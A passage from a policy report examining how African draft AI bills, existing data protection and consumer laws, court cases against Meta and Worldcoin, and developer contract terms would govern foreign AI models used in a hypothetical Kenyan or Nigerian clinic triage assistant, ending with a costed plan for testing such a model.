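| Keep records for five years | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Probably not, though it holds the training records |
| Tell users about limits and bias | Yes | Yes | Arguably, for its own model |
| File an annual report | No | Yes | Probably not |
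| Provide human oversight of critical decisions | Yes | Yes | Arguably, as the model's designer |

The inspectors would want to know what went wrong. The firm's logs would show whether the software had cut off the last line of the nurse's note or a dropped connection had delayed the answer. If the model misread *homa*, the firm could show the input and output but could not explain the error. It could resend the note to see whether the error recurred, as long as the developer still offered that version of the model.

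Training records would be a bigger problem. The Nairobi firm has never seen the data the US company used to train its model, so it could not keep records of that data. Read strictly, clause 26 would put almost every Kenyan product built on a closed model in breach. The commissioner would probably have to accept something less, such as a summary from the developer, but the bill does not require the developer to write one. Failing to keep the records is not in itself a crime, though the office could order the firm to produce them and perhaps fine it.

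The firm could partly address bias. It could test whether the assistant ranks patients differently when the nurse writes in Dholuo, report the results, and add a glossary to its instructions so that the model treats *homa* as a possible fever. But it could not retrain a closed model or find out which similar errors the developer already knows about.

Clinics and local firms need some of these duties. The clinic decides whether the nurse checks each ranking, and a developer in California could not do that. But the bill would make the firm responsible for the model without giving it a right to information about it. The firm would have to get that information by contract, and a small customer has little bargaining power.

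The committee's main concern was also the burden on small companies. Ngugi thinks the concern is justified because Kenya's AI industry consists mostly of start-ups that adapt open-source tools on thin margins. *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill* (Nyongesa, 2026) warns that rules designed for billion-dollar companies could apply to a university student with a small digital project. This could happen if the student releases a product, since the definition of a provider has no minimum size, but the heaviest duties would apply only in the high-risk sectors.

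TechTrendsKE's *Kenya Draws a Line Around AI Use but Not Around Its Value* (2026) argues that the bill would leave the real leverage abroad. Companies gather data and train models in countries that Kenyan law hardly touches, and most of the economic value is fixed before a product reaches Nairobi. This criticism and the committee's concern that the bill would require too much of Kenyan firms could both be correct.

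### Nigeria's two routes

Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would regulate AI systems as part of a much larger law on electronic records, online trade and digital government. A separate bill, the Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill, is aimed mainly at foreign companies.

Neither draft is law. Techpoint Africa's *Nigeria AI law*, a compliance guide produced with AI and checked by editors, gives March 2026 as the expected date for the E-Governance Bill to pass. Buza and Taha, whose information runs to July 2026, record only its first readings in both chambers in 2024. They also list it among the bills that do not regulate AI directly. This is hard to reconcile with policy analyst Victoria Adaramola's summary in *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, which describes a whole framework for AI. The two accounts may refer to different versions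 of the bill.

According to Adaramola, developers and deployers would both have to manage risk in proportion to the harm a system could do. The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) would write the detailed rules and enforce them. It could audit companies, accredit independent auditors, order corrections and suspend a system it judged an imminent risk. Techpoint Africa also reports requirements for yearly "algorithmic impact statements" and conformity assessments for high-risk systems, which Adaramola doesn't mention.

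Techpoint Africa and Adaramola also disagree about risk classes. Techpoint Africa says the bill has four tiers much like Kenya's. Adaramola reports that the bill does not classify risks itself but lists factors for NITDA to consider, such as a system's purpose, the severity of possible harm, whether the effects are reversible and how autonomous the system is. Adaramola's summary is safer to rely on, since Techpoint Africa tells readers to check the penalties and deadlines against the signed text.

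#### ₦10 million or 2%

The conflict over fines matters more for foreign developers. Adaramola gives a maximum of ₦10 million (about $7,300) or 2% of the previous year's gross revenue in Nigeria, depending on how serious the breach is. Techpoint Africa gives the same figures but says "whichever is higher" and does not limit the revenue to Nigeria. Neither quotes the clause, and only its exact wording could settle the question.

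The two figures, ₦10 million and 2% of annual revenue in Nigeria, are equal for a company that earns ₦500 million a year there. For a developer that earns ₦20 billion there, 2% would be ₦400 million (about $293,000). If the higher figure applies, that would be the developer's maximum fine for any breach. If the percentage is reserved for serious breaches, as Adaramola's summary suggests, the maximum for a lesser breach would be ₦10 million. "Whichever is higher" would also be hard on small firms, since a start-up with revenue of ₦50 million could be fined a fifth of it.

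#### The same clinic in Kano

If the clinic were in Kano, in northern Nigeria, where the nurse would write in Hausa, it would be a deployer. A local software firm would presumably be a developer of the assistant, so both would have to manage its risks. According to Techpoint Africa, NITDA would not accept the firm's use of a third-party API as a defence. The firm would have to document its product, build its own audit layer and explain decisions made with the help of a foreign model.

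The foreign company is also a developer in the ordinary sense of the word, and two details in Adaramola's summary suggest that the bill might cover it. First, the bill as a whole applies to some activity "in relation to Nigeria" as well as within it. Second, NITDA would consider how much control an "AI agent" has over a system. That term probably means a person or company, not a piece of software, because the bill would also require AI agents to cooperate with regulators. If so, NITDA could give heavier duties to whoever controls the model, which is the US company if the model is closed.

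The power to suspend is the strongest safety tool in either country's bill, because NITDA could use it without the developer's consent. If the assistant kept misreading emergencies described in Hausa, NITDA could order the local firm to switch it off. The developer would lose one customer, but the same model would keep answering medical questions in the developer's own app and in other firms' products unless NITDA acted against those too.

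#### A bill for foreign companies

The Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill would apply mainly to foreign digital companies that earn money from Nigerian users, including through AI training and cloud computing. As Adaramola describes it, these companies would have to store and process Nigerian users' data in Nigeria and get NITDA's approval before sending any abroad. A company that trained models on Nigerian data would have to pay 2% of its annual Nigerian revenue into an AI development fund and do at least 30% of its AI research with that data in Nigeria. Penalties would range from 10% of annual Nigerian turnover to ₦1 billion, about $733,000.

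Buza and Taha describe a Senate bill, SB 722, in similar terms, and it may be the same one. It reached the Senate in February 2025 and would require foreign data companies to open a Nigerian office and impose a levy on those earning more than ₦10 billion in Nigeria. Another proposal, SB 650, would require any organisation that processes Nigerians' personal data, including AI operators, to have a fixed presence in the country.

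Unlike Kenya's, these bills would make a foreign company establish a local presence that a regulator can reach. But their requirements cover data, offices and money. A developer could store every record in Lagos and pay the full levy without ever testing how its model answers medical questions in Hausa. The research rule might help indirectly if it gave Nigerian researchers jobs in which they found problems with such answers.

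The data rule could even make the Kano clinic less safe. If the nurse's notes could not go to a server in the United States, the developer might host its model in Nigeria, or it might decide that the market was too small to justify doing so. In the second case, the local firm could switch to a small open-weight model on its own computer. Models of this kind did badly in the Hausa medical study, so the nurse might get worse advice.

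Other Nigerian bills would set up an AI commission, create a general framework for AI and regulate AI diagnostic tools in healthcare. The diagnostic tools bill would be the most relevant to a clinic, but Buza and Taha note that the full texts of the AI-specific bills are not public.

### Morocco, Ghana, Ethiopia and Egypt

Morocco's draft comes closest to requiring tests. According to Buza and Taha, a bill in the House of Representatives would ban AI systems with unacceptable risks, set design and testing requirements for AI providers and require authorisation for AI in critical infrastructure. If "provider" includes foreign companies, a developer might have to show test results before its system reached Moroccan users. If it covers only the company that sells the finished product, a software firm in Casablanca would have the same problem as the Nairobi firm. The authorisation rule is more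 certain to work because a Moroccan power company would need permission wherever its model came from. A separate bill in the upper house would create a national agency for AI governance.

Ghana's Emerging Technologies Bill had not reached parliament by July 2026. It contains principles on transparency, human oversight and non-discrimination, and would set up an agency with an AI division that could write rules for safe deployment. How the bill would affect foreign developers depends mostly on those rules.

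Ethiopia's position is less certain. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), the law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u report that Ethiopia and Kenya have both tabled bills based on the European Union's system of risk classes. Buza and Taha also cover Ethiopia, but the only legislative proposals they list outside Nigeria are from Ghana, Kenya and Morocco. If the Ethiopian bill follows the European classes closely, it would ban the worst uses and set conditions for others, but it is unclear whether it would impose any duties on model developers.

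Egypt has an AI strategy and a governance framework but apparently no bill yet. Yilma and Mutung'u describe it as still considering legislation.

### Use or capability?

A law can regulate AI by how people use it, for example in clinics, banks or police stations, or by what a model is able to do. Rules based on capability apply to a model even if nobody has yet put it to a dangerous use. Since capability is hard to measure, a law may use the amount of computing that went into training as a rough substitute, as the EU's law does for its strictest model rules.

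| Draft | What triggers its main duties | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya's AI Bill | Sector and level of risk | None |
| Nigeria's E-Governance Bill | Purpose, possible harm, autonomy and control | None in the published summaries |
| Nigeria's Digital Sovereignty Bill | Foreign company, Nigerian revenue and data | A levy on training with Nigerian data, but no safety rule |
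| Morocco's bill on the use of AI | Level of risk; use in critical infrastructure | None in Buza and Taha's summary |
| Ghana's draft | Development and use of emerging technologies | None in Buza and Taha's summary |
| Ethiopia's draft | Level of risk | Unclear |

On this evidence, the drafts that deal with safety regulate mostly by use. Only the Kenyan bill is detailed enough to test this properly, and it leaves some room to regulate by capability. It defines a high-risk system by the size of the risk, "as prescribed by regulations", and critical sectors are only one way to specify which systems qualify. A cabinet secretary could perhaps add general-purpose models by regulation. The commissioner could also try to ban a model that helped people make biological weapons, as a severe threat. But the bill contains no test for such abilities and no threshold for computing power. In Nigeria, autonomy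 is the factor closest to capability, since it depends partly on how the system works.

Latif calls the lack of rules for foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models on which others build) the bill's most important structural gap. This is right for catastrophic risks, because a person seeking help with a weapon would probably use an ordinary chatbot. Such a chatbot belongs to none of Kenya's critical sectors, and no clinic or bank would be involved to carry out a risk assessment.

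The case for regulating AI by its use is stronger for everyday medical harm than Latif allows. A rule limited to the most capable models would have missed the five small models that did so badly in Hausa, but covered the frontier model that seemed to do well. Kenya's bill would cover small models in both clinics and farms, because its high-risk sectors include agriculture as well as health. An inspector in Kisumu can also see how a nurse uses the assistant much more easily than how a company in California trained its model.

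The two approaches can also be combined. Latif proposes that when Kenyan deployers use a foreign model in high-risk settings, its developer should have to register with the commissioner, supply technical documents and submit to assessments of the system as used in Kenya. Use in a clinic would trigger the rule, but the duty would fall on the developer, which knows the model. The Nairobi firm would then have a right to request the documents.

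The legal basis for binding a foreign developer would be its system's effect within Kenya. Latif compares this with Kenya's 2020 digital services tax, which applied to foreign companies that earned money from Kenyan users without an office in Kenya. South Korea's AI law also places duties on foreign operators whose services Koreans use.

The tax comparison shows that Kenya can claim this kind of authority, but it gives less reason to think Kenya could enforce it. A foreign company can pay a tax without opening its systems to anyone, whereas assessing a closed model requires documents, technical staff and perhaps special access. Latif acknowledges that Kenya lacks the EU's market power. The commissioner's best threat would be to stop Kenyan clinics and banks from using an unregistered model. That would hurt Kenyan customers first, and a developer that earned little in Kenya might accept the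 loss.

### When the model is already in Kenya

If the Nairobi firm downloaded an open-weight model such as Qwen and ran it on a server in its own office, the bill's enforcement powers would work much better. Inspectors could enter the office, examine the system and make the firm repeat the request about *homa* on the same version of the model. They could also order a correction that the firm would be able to make. If the firm trained the model further on Kenyan medical notes, it could keep full records of that training.

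The Nairobi firm still could not record what data Alibaba originally used to train Qwen, because publishing a model's weights does not disclose its training data. Alibaba's legal position is also unclear. It developed the model and released it under its own name, but the bill does not specify whether posting free files on a foreign website counts as placing a system on the market. The bill also has no special rule or exemption for open-weight models. The Nairobi firm would clearly be the provider of the assistant, and the commissioner would have little reason to pursue anyone else.

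This could work tolerably well for clinics, because a business with an address provides the system as a product. It would fail for people who use open weights to cause harm in private. Someone who ran a model at home to write ethnic incitement might claim to fall outside the definition of a deployer. The bill's offence on harmful synthetic content would not help much either, because it covers only content that uses a person's image, voice or likeness. Police could still use other criminal laws, but they would have to find the person without a developer's records.

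Nigeria's suspension power has a similar limit. NITDA could order the Kano firm to stop using a dangerous version of an open model, and the firm could comply the same day, but every other copy in the country would keep running until NITDA found out who had it.

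## Who answers for harm under the laws and contracts already in force?

Kenya's AI bill has stalled and Nigeria's are still drafts. If the child in Kisumu were harmed tomorrow, the mother's lawyer would have to rely on laws written for personal data, faulty products and computer crime. Several of these laws already apply to companies with no local office. Regulators, workers and private citizens in Nigeria and Kenya have used laws like these against Meta, the American owner of Facebook and WhatsApp. They have won favorable rulings more often than they have received money.

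### Data protection law

Some African data protection laws restrict automated processing that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, according to *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* by Akana and King'ori. Akana and King'ori found few cases in which a regulator had applied these laws to AI, and they cite administrative actions against facial recognition in Senegal and Morocco.

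Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, Nigeria's of 2023 and South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act all have such a rule, though they differ in reach and in the size of their fines.

| | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions made solely by a machine | Right to refuse those with serious effects, with exceptions | Much the same | Much the same |
| Impact assessment | Before high-risk processing | Before high-risk processing | A general duty of each organisation's information officer |
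| Foreign companies | Covered if they process data about people in Kenya | Covered if they process data about people in Nigeria | Covered if they use means of processing located in South Africa |
| Highest administrative fine | 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | ₦10 million or 2% of annual gross revenue, whichever is higher | 10 million rand |

The rule on automated decisions covers only those made "solely" by automated means, so it probably doesn't apply to the clinic, where the assistant ranks the patients but the nurse decides whom to see. The mother's lawyer could argue that a nurse with a full waiting room just follows the ranking, but that would be hard to prove for one particular afternoon. The rule works better against a bank that lets a model reject loan applications without anyone looking at them. A rejected applicant could then demand that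 a person reconsider.

The duty to assess risks falls mainly on the clinic. The clinic is legally the "controller" because it decides why and how to use patients' data, while the Nairobi firm and the US developer would normally process the data on its behalf. A regulator could reasonably expect the assessment to cover the risk of a wrong ranking, but the clinic knows even less about the model than the firm does.

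The requirement that personal data be accurate may be more useful. If the assistant labels a child with malaria as having a cold, the clinic arguably holds a false health record. Kenya's Act lets people claim compensation for damage, including distress, caused by a breach of its requirements. No Kenyan court seems to have decided whether a model's wrong guess counts as inaccurate data.

All of this applies only when personal data is involved. If a father asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a ten-kilogram child and gets a dangerous answer, the company may still have handled his data properly.

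### Faulty products and deliberate misuse

South Africa's law would help that father most. Under section 61 of its Consumer Protection Act of 2008, the producer, importer, distributor and retailer of unsafe or defective goods are liable for death, injury or illness, and the victim does not have to prove negligence. The Act's definition of goods includes software, data and licences to use them. A company that provides access to goods as part of a service also counts as their supplier, so a developer could not easily escape liability by arguing that it only sells access to a model.

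The word "importer" makes the section particularly relevant to foreign systems. If the triage firm were in Johannesburg, a family could sue it without pursuing a claim in California. The family would still have to show that the product was defective or unsafe, which is difficult when every model makes some mistakes, and that the bad ranking caused the harm. The section would not cover a refused loan, because it covers economic loss only when it results from physical harm.

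Kenyan law is less specific. Article 46 of the constitution gives consumers a right to goods and services of reasonable quality, to protection of their health and safety, and to compensation for injury from defects. A claim under Article 46 against the clinic or the firm would be fairly conventional. Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 makes suppliers liable for damage from defective goods or services and applies to commercial activity that has an effect in Nigeria.

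Cybercrime laws mostly apply to the person using the computer. Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act punishes fraud, identity theft and knowingly spreading false messages, according to Chambers' *TMT 2026* (2026), a legal guide by the Lagos firm ǼLEX. Since a 2024 amendment, sending false messages is an offence only if the sender intends to cause a breakdown of law and order or a threat to life. Someone who used a model to write incitement in Hausa could meet that test. The model's developer almost certainly would not, because it had no such intention.

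Nigeria also has a code of practice under which online platforms should remove unlawful content and take care to prevent its upload. A chatbot's answer is not an upload, and the code gives developers little guidance on handling unlawful answers.

### Harms that none of these laws covers

These laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt or a company has mishandled data. None requires a developer to find out whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, or to tell an African government if it can.

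They also work badly for harm that is spread thinly across many places. Suppose the assistant is slightly worse at recognising emergencies in Dholuo than in English, and a few children die as a result over a year across 200 clinics. No family could prove that its child would have lived with a better model, and no regulator would have the figures, because clinics have no duty to report AI errors to anyone who would compile them.

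A developer could also cause harm by withdrawing a model that a country's clinics relied on. Patients might suffer even though the product had no defect and nobody misused their data. Only a contract would give the clinics any right to advance notice.

A person who misuses an open-weight model anonymously at home may have broken several laws, but the victim has nobody to sue.

### Nigeria's fines against Meta

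The cases against Meta are the best available test of whether an African authority can make a foreign technology company obey, though they concern privacy, advertising and social media, not language models.

| Case | Sum or order | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria's consumer regulator against Meta and WhatsApp | $220 million fine | Tribunal upheld it in April 2025; settlement talks in September 2026 |
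| Nigeria's data protection regulator against Meta | $32.8 million fine and eight corrective orders | Set aside in a settlement, November 2025 |
| Nigeria's advertising regulator against Facebook Nigeria | ₦60 billion fine (about $44 million) | Court annulled it in mid-2026 |
| Femi Falana against Meta, Nigeria | Damages, probably $25,000 | Meta has appealed |
| Content moderators against Meta, Kenya | $1.6 billion claimed | Court accepted jurisdiction; rulings postponed in February 2026 |
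| Abrham Meareg and others against Meta, Kenya | $2.4 billion fund claimed | Court let the case proceed in April 2025 |
| Katiba Institute and others against Worldcoin, Kenya | Deletion of biometric data | Ordered in May 2025 |

Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) fined Meta $220 million in July 2024, after a 38-month investigation with the data protection authority. The violations included sharing Nigerians' data without authorisation, according to ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million for violating data protection*. Meta appealed to a specialist tribunal. The FCCPC (2025) announced that the tribunal had upheld the fine and almost all of the commission's orders, and had added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation. The law firm Michalsons notes that the tribunal also agreed that WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy broke Nigerian data rules.

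Meta had 60 days to pay the $220 million fine, according to Nairametrics' *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 million fine* (2025), but it vowed to fight instead (Jamiu, *Will Meta lawsuits shape Africa's data privacy laws?*, 2025). Nearly 17 months after the judgment, the company was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the commission, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

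A settlement has already undone most of the other large fine. After a 17-month investigation into how Meta used the data of more than 60 million Nigerians, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission fined the company $32.8 million in February 2025, or about 55 cents per person. Meta sued and threatened to close its services in Nigeria. They settled on 30 October, and a court made the agreement a judgment four days later. Nobody published the terms until the newspaper Premium Times obtained certified copies, as allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026) recounts.

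The commission had ordered Meta to assess how its algorithms amplify the processing of personal data and how this affects human rights and democracy in Nigeria, which is close to what an AI regulator might want. That order and another, which would have given Nigerian users and businesses opportunities similar to those in Europe and the United States, were dropped. In place of the detailed orders, Meta promised its "best endeavours" to improve its data protection measures, in line with duties Nigerian law already imposed. The commission can still act on future breaches, but it gave up the right to pursue past ones.

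Accounts differ on whether Meta paid anything. According to TheNigeriaLawyer, the commission's spokesperson said that Meta paid the government an undisclosed part of the fine and that joint projects covered the rest, including privacy campaigns on Facebook and a translation of the data protection law into local languages. Babalola, a lawyer who has also sued Meta for a private client, read the judgment and found that it requires no payment beyond legal fees. Both accounts could be true if Meta paid under some other arrangement, but then the public would have no way to check.

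The commission defends the deal as a way to correct behaviour without driving out business. That aim is fair, but the commission gave up the most specific corrections, among other things, and Nigerians have little evidence that Meta treats their data differently now.

### Suing the local office

Nigeria's advertising regulator took action against two targets and failed with both. In 2022 it sued Meta itself for ₦30 billion over advertisements that had not gone through the country's approval process. Meta replied that it was a foreign company outside the court's jurisdiction. A judge struck out the case in July 2024, after the regulator gave notice that it was withdrawing, according to Nairametrics' *Nigerian court strikes out Advertising Regulatory Council of Nigeria's N30 billion illegal* (2024).

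Three months later the regulator demanded ₦60 billion from Facebook Nigeria Operations Limited. The Federal High Court annulled the fine for two main reasons (Soyele, 2026, *Court Declares ARCON's N60bn Fine Against Facebook Nigeria Illegal*). The regulator had fined the company without a conviction or a hearing, even though the law treats the conduct as a crime. It had also failed to prove that the Nigerian company owned, operated or controlled Facebook or Instagram.

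THISDAY's *ARCON vs. Facebook* (2026) argues that the second reason will have a longer effect than the fine, because it leaves Nigerian consumers unsure whom to hold responsible. The court's finding depended on the evidence in this case, so a regulator with stronger evidence might do better. Still, the finding should caution lawmakers who hope to control AI developers by requiring them to open a local office. A Lagos office that only sells subscriptions may have no power over the model, and a court may refuse to treat it as the developer.

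### A false video

In January 2025 a video on Facebook used Femi Falana's image and an imitation of his voice to claim that the prominent Nigerian lawyer had suffered from a prostate condition for 16 years. Innovation Village describes the video as a deepfake advertisement. Falana sued Meta, and a year later the Lagos High Court ruled in his favour.

Meta argued that it was in the United States, that Falana had not followed the procedure for serving papers abroad, and that a third party had made the video. According to TheNigeriaLawyer, the judge held that the service rule does not apply to claims about fundamental rights. The judge also found that Meta should have foreseen the risk and provided safeguards, and that it had breached the requirement in Nigeria's data protection law to handle personal data fairly and accurately.

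The size of Falana's award against Meta is uncertain. TheNigeriaLawyer and SCC Online's *High Court of Lagos State awards USD 25 Million damages against Meta* give $25 million, while Channels TV's *Court Rules In Falana's Favour, Awards $25,000 As Damages Against Meta* and Techpoint Africa's report on Meta's appeal, *Meta contests $25,000 Falana judgment, citing jurisdictional flaws*, give $25,000. The smaller figure is more likely, since Falana had asked for $5 million and courts seldom award five times the claim.

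This reasoning would pose a greater legal risk to a model developer than it does to Meta. When a chatbot generates a false claim that a real person has an illness, the claim comes from the developer's own model rather than an outside user, so the developer would find it harder to present itself as a mere host. But a single judge issued the judgment, and the appeal could reverse it.

### Jurisdiction in Kenya

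The first Kenyan cases against Meta came from people who screened Facebook posts in Nairobi. According to a Conflict of Laws overview, former moderator Daniel Motaung sued Meta and its contractor Sama in May 2022 over alleged trafficking, poor working conditions and union busting. Another 185 moderators sued over mass dismissals and are seeking $1.6 billion.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the cases. It lost on appeal in September 2024, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports that the moderators' lawyer had told the court a foreign company can do business in Kenya without a physical office, and that Meta's companies already pay Kenya's digital services tax.

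The moderators won the right to sue but still have no verdict. In February 2026 the labour court postponed its rulings in both cases, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta* (2026). Motaung had by then waited almost four years. Naftali Wambalo, another of the moderators, told Capital News (2026) that the delay was "a profound failure of the judicial promise".

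The case closest to AI safety concerns Facebook's recommendation algorithm. Abrham Meareg's father died in an attack in Ethiopia after Facebook posts singled him out. Meareg and another Ethiopian are suing Meta alongside the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional research group. They say the algorithm promoted hatred and that Meta protected African users less well than others. They want a $2.4 billion fund for victims, according to allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta*.

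Meta asked the High Court to strike out the petition, arguing that it had no employees in Kenya and that the dispute was about a contract, since every user accepts terms that send disputes to American courts. The judge refused to dismiss the petition before hearing the evidence because it raised serious questions about human rights (Kenya Law, *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC*, 2025).

This decision let the case continue but did not find Meta liable. The judge also relied on the claim that moderators in Kenya had made, or failed to make, the decisions at issue. A developer that sells API access from California may have nobody in Kenya doing comparable work. OpenAI previously used Sama's workers in Kenya to label violent and abusive text while building a safety filter for ChatGPT, but that link would help a worker's claim far more than the claim of a patient whom a triage tool had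 ranked too low.

Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025) records that the judge certified the case for a larger bench. The petitioners want that bench to address algorithmic bias and the protection of human rights in the age of AI, among other issues. Amnesty International's *Meta Can be Sued in Kenya for Role in Ethiopia Conflict* (2025) welcomed the ruling as a step towards holding companies like Meta to account. Meta has sought permission to appeal.

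### Worldcoin

Another Kenyan case led to a firm order within two years. Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, gave Kenyans cryptocurrency in 2023 in return for scans of their eyes and faces. The Katiba Institute and others challenged the project in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation*, named after the company behind it.

In May 2025 the High Court found that the companies had broken the Data Protection Act because they had not carried out an adequate impact assessment and because consent obtained with a payment was not valid. The court imposed no fine, but it ordered them to delete the biometric data within seven days under the Data Commissioner's supervision and barred them from collecting more without a proper assessment and valid consent.

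The order was simple, so it was much easier to supervise than Meta's promise of best endeavours. The order also shows that an impact assessment can decide a case, so a clinic or ministry that introduced an AI tool without one would risk having to switch the tool off.

Deletion would be harder with a language model than with a file of iris scans, which a company can erase. If a company has trained a model on a patient's notes, deleting the notes does not change the model, and removing their influence may require retraining it.

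### From Meta to a model developer

African courts have shown they will hear claims against a foreign company when the harm occurs in their country, especially when the claim concerns constitutional rights. The same should apply to claims against OpenAI or Alibaba. Kenya's and Nigeria's data protection laws should also cover these companies, since both laws apply based on where the affected people are.

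The regulators' bargaining position is less likely to carry over to AI developers. Meta sells advertising in Nigeria and has tens of millions of users there, so it has reason to negotiate even when it threatens to leave. A developer that earns little in Kenya would lose less by leaving. Tax law can define presence by revenue instead. Chambers notes that Nigeria can tax a foreign digital company once it earns over ₦25 million there, about $18,000. No existing law uses a similar threshold to require safety tests.

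None of the cases required a court to decide whether a product gave correct answers. The Worldcoin judge had to rule on an impact assessment and consent. A judge in the Kisumu case would have to decide how often a model may misread *homa* before it counts as defective, and existing law provides no standard for this.

### What the developer's terms allow

Between companies, the contract usually matters more than any of these laws. The Nairobi firm almost certainly accepted the developer's standard terms online.

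The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms put African customers under California law and provided the service "as is", with no promise of accurate output. Each company limited its liability, with some exceptions, to what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. If the Nairobi firm spends $300 a month, it could normally recover at most $3,600, which is less than it would cost to have experts grade 500 answers.

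OpenAI's consumer terms limit the company's liability to individuals outside Europe to $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater. A user of the free version in Kano could therefore claim at most $100 under the contract, if a court upheld the limit.

The terms also make the customer responsible for medical use. OpenAI's 2025 usage policies barred tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and Anthropic's required a qualified person to review such output. The clinic's nurse may satisfy both requirements. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API prohibited any use in clinical practice. A firm that built the triage assistant on that service without a separate agreement would be in breach, even though a Gemini model was among the best performers in the Rwandan study.

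Developers revise these documents often, and a large customer can negotiate better ones. A small Kenyan firm probably can't.

The mother has signed nothing, so the liability cap does not limit her claim against the developer. But OpenAI's business terms required customers to cover third-party claims arising from the customers' applications. If she sued OpenAI in Nairobi and won, OpenAI might require the local firm to pay the damages.

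A clause choosing American courts does not always stop a Kenyan court from hearing a case, as the Meareg ruling illustrates. But that petition was about constitutional rights. In an ordinary dispute over a failed service, a Kenyan judge would be more likely to enforce the clause.

Open-weight licences contain even fewer commitments from the developer. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that disclaims all warranties and almost all liability except where the law forbids this. Apache 2.0 has no clause on governing law, while Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 specifies California law. However, a firm using an open-weight model can keep a working version for as long as it likes, which protects it against sudden withdrawal better than most paid contracts do.

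### Agreements with governments and donors

A ministry or a large foundation has far more bargaining power than the Nairobi firm. It could ask for test results, notice of model changes, a deadline for reporting dangerous errors, and continued service while clinics move to another product. Little is known about whether the recent African agreements contain such terms.

The Gates Foundation and OpenAI have committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to Horizon1000, a programme that aims to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The announcement did not include the agreement, which does not appear to be public. Patients therefore cannot tell who has to test the tools in Kinyarwanda, who must be told about a harmful answer, or who will pay for the service after 2028.

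Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Rwanda in February 2026. The company says it covers health, education and the public sector, and gives government developers access to its Claude models, training and credits. Its full text does not seem to be public. Such memoranda usually record intentions, so the detailed duties may be in later contracts or may not exist. The same uncertainty applies to the African Union's memorandum with Google.

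Donated tools may also arrive without the specification, competition and written contract that procurement law normally requires. Kenya's 2015 procurement law exempts many purchases made under agreements with foreign governments and agencies. A ministry can still refuse a gift that comes without test results, but officials may find that difficult if they would otherwise have no tool.

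## Which African bodies can test an imported model?

A ministry that asks for test results before it accepts a triage tool needs someone to check them, and perhaps to run a new test in Dholuo. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, Cape Town and Mbabane have new centres, and African researchers have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these bodies is known to have the power to stop a clinic from using a foreign model.

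### What a test requires

An evaluator needs access to the model, computing power, trained staff, people who speak the patients' languages and someone who knows how the clinic works. A person or office must also have a duty to act on the result, or a bad score will have no effect.

A tester who pays for access to a closed model sees only its replies. Only the developer can let outsiders examine the model's inner workings, switch off its safeguards or try it before release. Customer access is enough for the Kisumu clinic, because its assistant uses the model in the same way. It is much less useful for finding out how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon if its safeguards failed.

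Ireri and colleagues advise African evaluators to test in tiers, using small, cheap models for most of the work and expensive ones only for the hard cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises similar advice from France's evaluation institute. Evaluators should first establish which decision the test will inform and which result would change it, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something.

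### Testing the triage assistant

Suppose the clinic and the Nairobi firm agree in advance that the nurse will not use the assistant if it advises waiting in more than 1 in 100 emergencies in any language the nurse writes in. A test could then run in four stages. The costs are rough estimates based on published prices.

| Stage | What the testers do | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Send the model 2,400 invented notes, five times each, and let a program mark the replies | $50 |
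| Expert review | Ask clinicians to grade 500 of the replies | $4,600 |
| Trial on the tablet | Watch nurses use the assistant with practice patients and a failing connection | Mostly staff time |
| Repeat | Run the screening again whenever the model changes | $50 each time |

The screening would start from 600 patients, 300 of them emergencies. Each patient's note would have versions in English, Swahili, Dholuo and a mix of Swahili and English, making 2,400 notes and 12,000 replies. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. If a reply averages 400 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, the minimum that Ireri and colleagues give for leading closed models, the replies would cost $48. Sending the notes would add a little to that. A model that reasons at length before answering might use ten times as many tokens, which would bring the bill to about $500.

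The test uses 300 emergencies because the limit is 1 miss in 100. If the assistant misses none of *n* emergencies, the testers can be about 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 emergencies. With 30 emergencies and no misses, the true rate could still be 10%. The calculation assumes that the invented notes resemble real ones, so somebody who has worked in such a clinic should write or check them. Kenya's collection of 5,107 clinical scenarios would be a good place to start.

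Clinicians would then read a random sample of the replies, along with some that the program marked as wrong. They might find that a note was ambiguous, or that the assistant ranked a patient correctly but added dangerous advice. The estimate uses the Rwandan study's figure of $9.17 per assessment.

If testers sent their notes straight to the model, neither stage would catch the software cutting off the last line of a note or a reply arriving twenty minutes late. The trial on the tablet is meant to catch these faults. UK AISI also summarises guidance from Singapore's institute on testing whole systems, which recommends testing under realistic conditions and measuring how a system reached its result as well as the result itself.

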